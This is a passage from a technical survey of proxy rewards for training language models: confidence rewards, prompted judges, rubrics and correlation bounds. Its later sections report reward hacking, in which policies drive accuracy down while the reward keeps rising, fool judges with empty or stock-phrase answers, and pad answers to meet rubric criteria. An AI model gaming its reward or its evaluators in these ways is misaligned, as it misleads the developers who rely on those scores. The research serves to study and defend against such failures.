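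- Majority vote: 1 if the response ends in the most common final answer among the samples for that prompt, and 0 otherwise

Entropy and self-certainty both use the whole distribution over next tokens, but they can disagree. Here are two distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

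Lower entropy means more confidence, so the top row is more confident by entropy and the bottom row by self-certainty. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how little probability the policy assigns to unsuitable tokens.

Majority vote compares only the final answers and does not use these probabilities. If the answer is 12 in five of eight samples, 15 in two and 10 in one, the five with 12 get a reward of 1. When all eight answers match, the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but not essays.

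None of these scores is the probability that an answer is correct. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding confidence or agreement can reinforce mistakes that a model's samples share.

### Early successes

In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO, a method they called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with policies rewarded for matching the true answers or the majority vote. They tested mathematics with GSM8K and MATH500, and programming with LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

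| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Majority vote kept almost all of the gain in mathematics, and self-certainty kept about three quarters of it. Self-certainty also improved programming, although the policy had trained only on mathematics. But the gain on LiveCodeBench depended on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, LiveCodeBench accuracy was 8.1%, lower than before training.

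RENT, the entropy method that Gorbett and Shirazi used as a baseline, comes from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. It improved all six chat models on all five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Some of the gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format. When trained with a reward for correct formatting alone, the same model reached 77.4% and 15.6%. RENT beat the formatting reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

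On every benchmark except GSM8K, these models trained on the test problems, though without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, RENT beat the formatting reward for only three of the six models. RENT's gains may therefore be partly specific to the problems the models trained on.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) deliberately trains on the test problems, using majority vote as the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives its results for AIME 2024. Before training, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of the problems. After 100 passes through the 30 problems, a single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the two figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

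These comparisons covered tasks with one right answer, so they used exact checkers rather than trained reward models. They show that confidence can partly replace an answer key in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about helpfulness or style, where developers normally need a reward model.

### Why confidence rewards sharpen the policy

He et al., who include the lead developer of TTRL, attribute both the gains and the later failures to sharpening, in which training on confidence moves probability towards responses that are already likely.

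Majority vote shows how this works. Suppose that a share p of the policy's samples ends in the most common answer. Those samples get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies their probability by exp(β) and renormalises. Their new share is

p′ = p · exp(β) / (p · exp(β) + 1 − p).

At β = 1, a share of 0.40 could rise to 0.64, and repeating the process from each new share could raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93. These figures are upper limits because one training update moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right.

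He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share of responses converges to 1 if that answer stays the most common and each update increases its share. In that limit, every response ends in that answer, but the reasoning remains as varied as it was among the responses that led to it. For entropy and sequence probability, they only sketch a proof, and they write that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

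The KL penalty in this calculation is relative to the latest policy, so the limit moves with every step. If the penalty were relative to the original policy, the share would stop at 0.64, but β = 1 is a very strong penalty. β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so a more typical coefficient of 0.005 gives β = 200. At that value, even an answer that starts with a share of 0.01 could grow to nearly 1. This helps explain why adding such a penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in the experiments.

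TTRL's results do not quite fit the theory. If the most common answer never changed, accuracy could not rise above that of the original majority vote. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose 17 points above that level, equivalent to about five more problems out of 30. The most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, probably because training on one problem affected the answers to others.

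### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. tested the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaged over 32 solutions per problem. At first, training on the majority vote produced accuracy equal to, and sometimes higher than, training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

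To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per prompt for five different rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Under the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

More samples made a majority vote more reliable but also made the policy collapse sooner. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per prompt and within 220 with 16, but it stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Splitting each batch of 64 prompts into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards computed for an older version of the policy.

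The rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Sequence probability | Answers became very short |
| Token entropy, average log-probability | Answers became repetitive |

The formulas explain the last two. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003, so the shorter response gets a higher reward regardless of its content. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding, as it did in on-policy distillation, because repeated tokens have almost no entropy and lower the average entropy. Majority vote doesn't directly reward brevity or padding, because it uses only the final answer.

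Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in their comparisons. Using the logarithm of the sequence probability as the reward quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while averaging that logarithm over tokens made a smaller model's answers too long. When low entropy was rewarded, the smaller model ended up printing the same character for every prompt. It had often repeated itself before training, and repetitive text has low entropy.

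### What happens to a single problem

A rising average could mean that training corrects wrong answers or that it makes right ones more frequent. To tell these apart, He and colleagues took 25 random problems from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for 100 passes, using average log-probability as the reward. They checked whether the model's answer was right when it always chose the most likely next token.

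Of the 25 answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already had. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. When it was, even a wrong first answer could change to the right one.

Training on one problem can still help with another, because the sharpening spreads between problems. The researchers chose six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two other problems then went from wrong to right. But direct training had corrected the same two, so the model was already more confident in the right answer to each. These two favourable cases can't show how often the spread helps.

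### Small training sets

Whether the policy collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, so the smaller sets got more passes. The policy collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the runs for 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

One proposed explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original, by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. Another, simpler explanation is that training may have largely stopped by itself, because the samples for each of the 32 problems soon agreed and their rewards tied.

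Training on small sets seems safe even when the majority answers are wrong. In one run, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was nearly always incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on the competition problems had improved. This counts against the idea that confidence works by identifying correct answers. The improvement must have come from something else, such as cleaner formatting or more orderly reasoning.

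Training directly on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition also avoided collapse and improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024. Adapting a model to a small batch of unlabelled problems is therefore the best-supported way to train on confidence.

### Predicting which models can learn

Models collapse at very different times. With majority vote as the reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the same Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed stable throughout. Larger models did not last longer, and Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

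He et al. turn this into a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards the true answers would give. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, and the collapse step predicted that gain better than sampling many solutions from the untrained model did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them on the true answers.

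The seven collapse steps under these fast settings were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Since they form two clusters, a strong correlation does not prove that the test can rank similar models. The test's formula also compares each reward with the true one, so detecting collapse requires an answer key, even though training the policy does not. This contradicts He and colleagues' claim that the test requires no true answers.

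### The same rewards on programming problems

Majority vote is harder to apply to code, because two correct programs can look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested only rewards based on probabilities. Two of the researchers had also worked on Intuitor. They trained DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. When trained with real test cases, the model reached 15.4% accuracy at step 100.

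| Reward | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (step 50) | 9.3 (step 200) |
| Token entropy | 16.6 (step 30) | 13.9 (step 160) |
| Average log-probability | 15.1 (step 50) | 13.9 (step 170) |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0 (step 40) | 13.3 (step 150) |

These results are consistent with those of He and colleagues on the main point. Every reward at first improved performance as much as training on test cases did, then led to a decline. Depending on the settings, answers either shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or grew until they reached the length limit. A KL penalty slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

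But self-certainty, which was among the most stable rewards in mathematics, ended lowest in these code runs. The same model had stayed stable in He and colleagues' mathematics runs, which used majority vote as the reward. So the time of collapse depends on the reward and the task as well as the model, and a diagnostic run in mathematics may not predict how long training on code will last.

Jin and colleagues also found that, after training on self-certainty, confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs and distinguished them less well than after training on test cases. The reward therefore becomes less informative as the policy learns to maximise it.

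The one clear exception was Qwen3-4B, a larger model that its developer had already trained to reason. On the main version of LiveCodeBench, it scored 41.5% when trained on self-certainty and 34.6% when trained on test cases. Self-certainty kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two rewards produced about the same score, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Size alone does not explain the exception, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model again did better with test cases (22.1%) than with the best confidence reward (17.1%).

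### The case for limited use

Supporters of confidence rewards need not claim that training can continue forever. Zhao and colleagues argue that the method is reliable if the developer sets it up properly, and offer two experiments as evidence.

One experiment compared self-certainty from the current policy with self-certainty from a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy scored by the frozen copy learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy text raised its score, but accuracy collapsed. The policy that scored itself remained stable. *NOVER* found a similar problem with frozen scorers. However, He and colleagues also used the current policy's own samples and probabilities, and their runs still collapsed later.

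The other experiment concerns advantage weighting. If a developer treats self-certainty as an ordinary loss and trains the network to increase it directly, the network can become more certain about any text. When Zhao and colleagues tested this, the policy improved at first and then collapsed. GRPO uses self-certainty only to compare finished responses. It raises the probability of the more confident ones and has no direct way to increase the score of a given text. This version was stable in their tests. However, the failures that He and colleagues and Jin and colleagues saw also occurred with GRPO, so advantage weighting delays the failure without removing its cause.

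The length of the runs probably explains much of the disagreement. One pass through 7,500 problems at 128 per update is about 59 updates. Zhao and colleagues also report a run of two passes in which self-certainty stayed at its peak while entropy declined. Both runs are far shorter than the 1,000 steps at which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed.

Early stopping is thus the strongest part of the defence, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward doesn't show this, because it keeps rising through the collapse. Testing the model on a few hundred problems with known answers would reveal a large fall in accuracy, and would require far fewer labels than training on true answers.

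An early checkpoint can serve as a starting point for training with true rewards. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues got 67.2% from one pass with self-certainty followed by one with true answers, compared with 64.4% from two passes with true answers. With 500 test problems, that difference could be noise. On code, Jin and colleagues found no benefit. Switching to test cases after 50 steps of self-certainty gave 15.1%, about the same as using test cases from the start, while switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. A short first stage may therefore reduce the number of test cases a developer has to write, but 40 further steps did not repair the damage from a long one.

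Restricting training to a small set is less reliable on code than in mathematics. Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench. Accuracy declined more slowly than on the full training set, but with self-certainty as the reward it still fell from 16% to 10%. He and colleagues had found training safe on 128 problems but not on 512. The two studies do not contradict each other, because 279 lies between those sizes and the rewards were different.

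### Voting without training

The most cautious option is to use agreement to choose among outputs and never train on it. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model writes. At several points in a response, it samples possible continuations and completes each one a few times. Completions that end in the most common answer get a reward of 1. It then picks a continuation at random, favouring those whose completions have a high average of exp(β · reward). With enough samples, this approximates the solution to the KL-penalised objective without changing the model.

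Li and colleagues compared four training-free rewards: the probabilities of the chosen tokens, entropy, self-certainty and agreement among samples, which they call self-consistency. The distribution of self-consistency rewards was closest to that of the true reward.

With this reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3% on four tests of mathematics, science and programming, up from 60.6%. A version trained with GRPO averaged 66.0%. The method needs no training, but each answer took about seven times as long to produce. A wrong answer can still win the majority vote, but the mistake doesn't affect other answers because the model's parameters never change.

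## A prompted language model as judge

Confidence rewards work best on problems with one right answer, and they cannot measure whether a reply is polite, complete or safe. A general language model can grade any quality a developer can describe in a prompt. Developers now use these grades as the reward for medical advice, scientific explanation and other open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

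### Turning a judgment into a reward

The simplest way to prompt the judge is to request a score, say from 1 to 10. With only ten possible scores, several responses in a GRPO group will often tie. Averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, breaks most ties. For example, if the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the reward is 6.7.

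A judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. GRPO needs one score per response, so the developer has to have the judge compare responses within a group and then count each response's wins. A group of eight has 28 pairs, which take 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Checking both orders is worthwhile because *JudgePanel* (2026) found that the order affected the choices of most judges specially trained for such comparisons.

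The third method scores an answer by the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when prompted with a question such as "Is this answer correct?" ArtifactReward and *TOPReward* do much the same for images and video. The judge needs only one forward pass and generates no text, and the scores rarely tie.

For open-ended tasks, the prompt usually contains a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last gets 0.7.

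### When a judge is cheap

Prices differ widely between judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 for each response, judging a training run of 76,800 responses (300 steps of 256) costs about $37 with GPT-4o-mini and about $806 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

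An 8-billion-parameter reward model would score the same responses in about 50 minutes, at the 39 milliseconds per output measured in the BLEU experiments. Labelling 66,000 synthetic pairs to train one would cost roughly $700 to $1,300. Using a small judge is therefore cheaper than building a reward model. One run with the large judge, however, can cost as much as the labels, and the next run costs the same. If a suitable reward model is free to download, even the small judge may save no money.

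Judges that reason at length use even more compute but don't necessarily judge better. In *RankJudge* (2026), the top-ranked judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used 1,723 tokens per comparison, while many mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000. Letting the policy judge its own outputs by the probability it assigns to "yes" takes the least compute and requires no second model.

### Direct RLAIF

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of skipping the reward model. In standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human annotators, and its preferences are used to train a reward model. Lee and colleagues found that this performed about as well as human feedback on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. In their direct RLAIF, an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward during training, and this did better than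 RLAIF with a trained reward model.

That result shows that a trained reward model can be unnecessary when its labels come from a language model anyway, but not that the judge labels well. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based on AI feedback inherits the supervising model's blind spots.

### Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give the most detailed account of training on the probability of "yes". They write a few general questions, called meta-questions, that apply to every prompt in a dataset. With pⱼₖ for the probability that judge j gives to the desired answer to question k, the reward is

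r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ · Σₖ wₖ · log pⱼₖ,

where the weights vⱼ and wₖ are set by hand. The logarithm means that a response has to do reasonably well on every question. With two equally weighted questions, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give −0.2, while 1.0 and 0.1 give −2.3.

In the main experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the single question "Is the answer correct?" The policy judged its own solutions using its current parameters. Across six runs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and closely followed that of a policy trained on the true answers. As with RENT, part of this gain may come from better formatting, but they report no control with a formatting reward.

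Asking the judge other questions changed other properties of the solutions. Asking whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, with the character count included in the prompt, nearly halved the length without a significant loss of accuracy. In another test, the policy saw the true answer during training and a random one at test time. Policies trained on true answers, or on the question about correctness, learned to justify whatever answer they saw. A policy trained on whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer still solved over 80% of the problems when shown a random answer.

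The method also worked as a supplement to labels. On a test of whether a model keeps to a supplied text that contradicts common knowledge, the base model scored 28.2%. Training on exact answers raised the score to 61.8%, and adding a question about whether the text supports the answer raised it to 70.4%. However, adding the question lowered average accuracy on eight reading datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%.

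When Rentschler and Roberts continued the GSM8K run well beyond its peak, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or calling it the only logical conclusion. Averaging the scores of four different judges made the reward smoother, but the policy learned patterns that most of them scored highly, and accuracy collapsed again.

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly at 1%. A likely reason is that these problems produce much larger differences in reward. Once the judge approves nearly everything, two responses might get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, a difference of 0.01 in log probability. When the judge can see the true answer, a right response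 might get 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, a difference of 6.9. Even one such problem in a hundred then outweighs the rest. But this depends on their training algorithm not dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does, so it may need more known answers.

### Judges and reward models on benchmarks

These experiments compared a judge's verdicts with true answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for a comparison with trained reward models. In five of the benchmark's six domains, a scorer must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The "precise instructions" domain tests whether a response follows constraints such as avoiding a certain letter, "safety" tests when to refuse, and "focus" tests whether a response stays on topic.

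*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on the same domains. The researchers also tuned the judges' instructions using 100 labelled cases per domain. A language model proposed ways of evaluating responses, and the researchers kept those that worked best on those cases. The table omits the sixth domain, which they left out.

| Accuracy (%) | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Average |
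|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (trained reward model) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tuned instructions | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 57.0 |
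| Qwen3-8B, tuned instructions | 64.3 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 93.3 | 80.5 | 70.5 |

The trained reward model scores 28 points higher than a plainly prompted Qwen3-8B of the same size. Much larger judges come closer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the trained model in mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer itself.

With tuned instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher than the reward model, but the two were not tested on quite the same cases because Yue and colleagues set aside the 100 cases used for tuning. That left only 60 cases for precise instructions. The most informative gain was in safety, from 68% to 96%. What a model should refuse depends on policy, and the untuned judge apparently lacked the policy more than the ability to apply it. But like the image judge tuned on about 200 examples, these judges are no longer quite training-free.

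Letting a judge write its own rubric for each prompt is less reliable. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 57.0% to 50.6% and left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's almost unchanged. The rubrics often omitted the criterion that separated the responses, because the model wrote them without seeing the responses.

The prompted judges in the first rows date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at recognising correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, whose pairs differ in correctness, GPT-4o scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. On MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, they scored 0.45 and 0.49, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 0.51. Newer judges have improved much less at judging chat preferences, which people also disagree about.

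A higher benchmark score also matters less for reinforcement learning than for selection. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results across 113 reward models. When they trained policies with 17 of these models, reward models scoring between 50 and 68 gave similar results. Some high-scoring models did badly because their base model differed from the policy's.

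### Answers with no content

None of these benchmarks includes responses that contain no answer at all. When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that their judge kept accepting such responses, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

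The researchers then tested ten such responses, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table compares how often judges accepted these responses with how well the same judges agreed with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accepted, average (%) | Accepted, worst case (%) | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
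| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

High agreement with people on ordinary answers did not mean that a judge would reject empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Among the Qwen models that were competent judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters were the most robust, so greater size did not help either.

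Zhao and colleagues tried three repairs:

- Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.
- Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, cut the larger model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.
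- Retraining a judge on 160,000 graded answers and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong almost eliminated the problem, at the cost of making it a trained verifier.

The success of the second repair in mathematics suggests that the judge was partly solving the problem and grading its own solution.

A flaw in the judge can cause a collapse only after the policy happens to produce responses that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define a pattern's exposure as the share of the policy's responses that show it, multiplied by the share of these that the judge accepts. If 2% of responses are empty in a certain way and the judge accepts 60% of those, a step with 256 responses rewards the pattern about three times.

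To make exploitation common enough to study, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 such patterns at different rates. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 training runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each success when there are six.

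Without the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the patterns, and in three runs against the most vulnerable judge, the policy trained for more than 300 steps without exploiting it. The danger is therefore greatest for long runs on hard prompts. Blocking a single pattern is a weak defence, because in all four runs where Lyu and colleagues tried it, the policy exploited a different one.

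### Rubrics

A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but a cheap judge may still apply it too generously. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. Before training, all five candidate judges wrongly accepted more criteria than they wrongly rejected, so they were optimistic proxies.

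At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Typical errors were accepting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or crediting a claim that the response only implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

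Even with the strong judge, the trained medical policy's advantage depended on the rubrics. The panel preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy scored higher by adding material. Recall has the same weakness, which produces long answers even if the judge has no bias toward length.

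Models that write rubrics can also introduce errors. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One was about the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, though the documents described no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", and an answer written to exploit it scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Across eleven rubric-writing models, such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of questions. The exact rates are uncertain because changing only the model that verified the attacks raised the rate on one harder set from 33% to as much as 76%.

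A policy can also raise its score through style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It usually found the rewarded feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Training with an unmodified judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, so real biases may take longer to do damage.

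Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no single trick is rewarded every time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate questions. On science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped.

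Stopping the ordinary science run early would have helped more than dropping half the criteria. That run peaked at 67.5, while the run that dropped half the criteria averaged 57.4 over its last 200 steps. As with confidence rewards, the peak is not visible in the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no second judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference panel's highest score. An expensive judge is also affordable if it is used only for checks. Grading 368 answers every 20 steps for 600 steps would cost about $116 at the prices and token counts above.

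## What separates the proxies that worked from those that failed

The table compares the seven kinds of proxy. Its second column lists each one's anchor, which is any information in the score that the policy cannot change by learning.

| Proxy | Anchor outside the policy | Against a trained reward model | Main failure | How hard it was optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | Reference answer | Near parity in one study, about three quarters of the gain in another | Made a finished chat model slightly worse | One pass through 5,000 prompts |
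| Embedding similarity | Reference answer, prompt or goal sentence | With length and variety added, better than a weak reward model and mostly worse than a strong one | High scores for near misses and half-finished tasks | Up to 5,000 steps |
| Classifier or detector | Categories learned from labelled data | A detector and a reward model damaged different qualities of images | Distorted objects, blanket refusal | About 3,000 steps |
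| Likelihood of a known answer | Reference answer | About equal to small trained verifiers | Reasoning disappeared on long answers | Over 200,000 steps in one report |
| A second model's likelihood | The second model | No direct test | False but typical statements, repetition in related methods | One pass through 5,000 prompts |
| The policy's own confidence | None | No direct test, but equal to exact checkers at first | Accuracy fell while the reward rose | About 1,000 steps |
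| Prompted judge | The judge's knowledge and written criteria | Better in one study, much less accurate at equal size on a benchmark | Empty answers accepted, padding rewarded | A few hundred steps |

The policy's own confidence is the only proxy without an anchor, and the only one for which nearly every long run got worse. But an anchor did not guarantee success, since policies also exploited judges and detectors. BLEU and the second model's likelihood look fairly safe, but researchers optimised them only briefly, and confidence rewards looked just as safe in short runs. The likelihood of a known answer has the best record, at least for short answers.

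### Correlation with the true reward

Perhaps the proxies that worked were simply those that correlated best with the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much protection such a correlation gives. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the original policy's outputs, and measure both rewards in standard deviations over those outputs. Then

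true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1)² over the original policy's outputs. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two policies are the same, but it grows much faster when the new policy concentrates on rare outputs. If the new policy produces only the outputs that were the rarest 1% under the original policy, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99.

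Suppose training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations and χ² is 9. With r = 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.77 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the bound is −1.2, which doesn't guarantee that the true reward rose.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound. One way to see it is to split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. With g for the proxy gain, optimisation raises the first part by r · g. In the worst case, the rest of the policy's movement goes entirely into lowering the remainder, which gives

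true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

In the example with r = 0.9, the new bound guarantees 0.83 instead of 0.77. Both bounds become positive when g² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ², so the new one guarantees a larger gain for good proxies but doesn't extend the guarantee to weaker ones.

The required correlation r rises quickly with optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the bounds guarantee an improvement only when r is above 0.42 for n = 4, 0.76 for n = 16 and 0.93 for n = 100.

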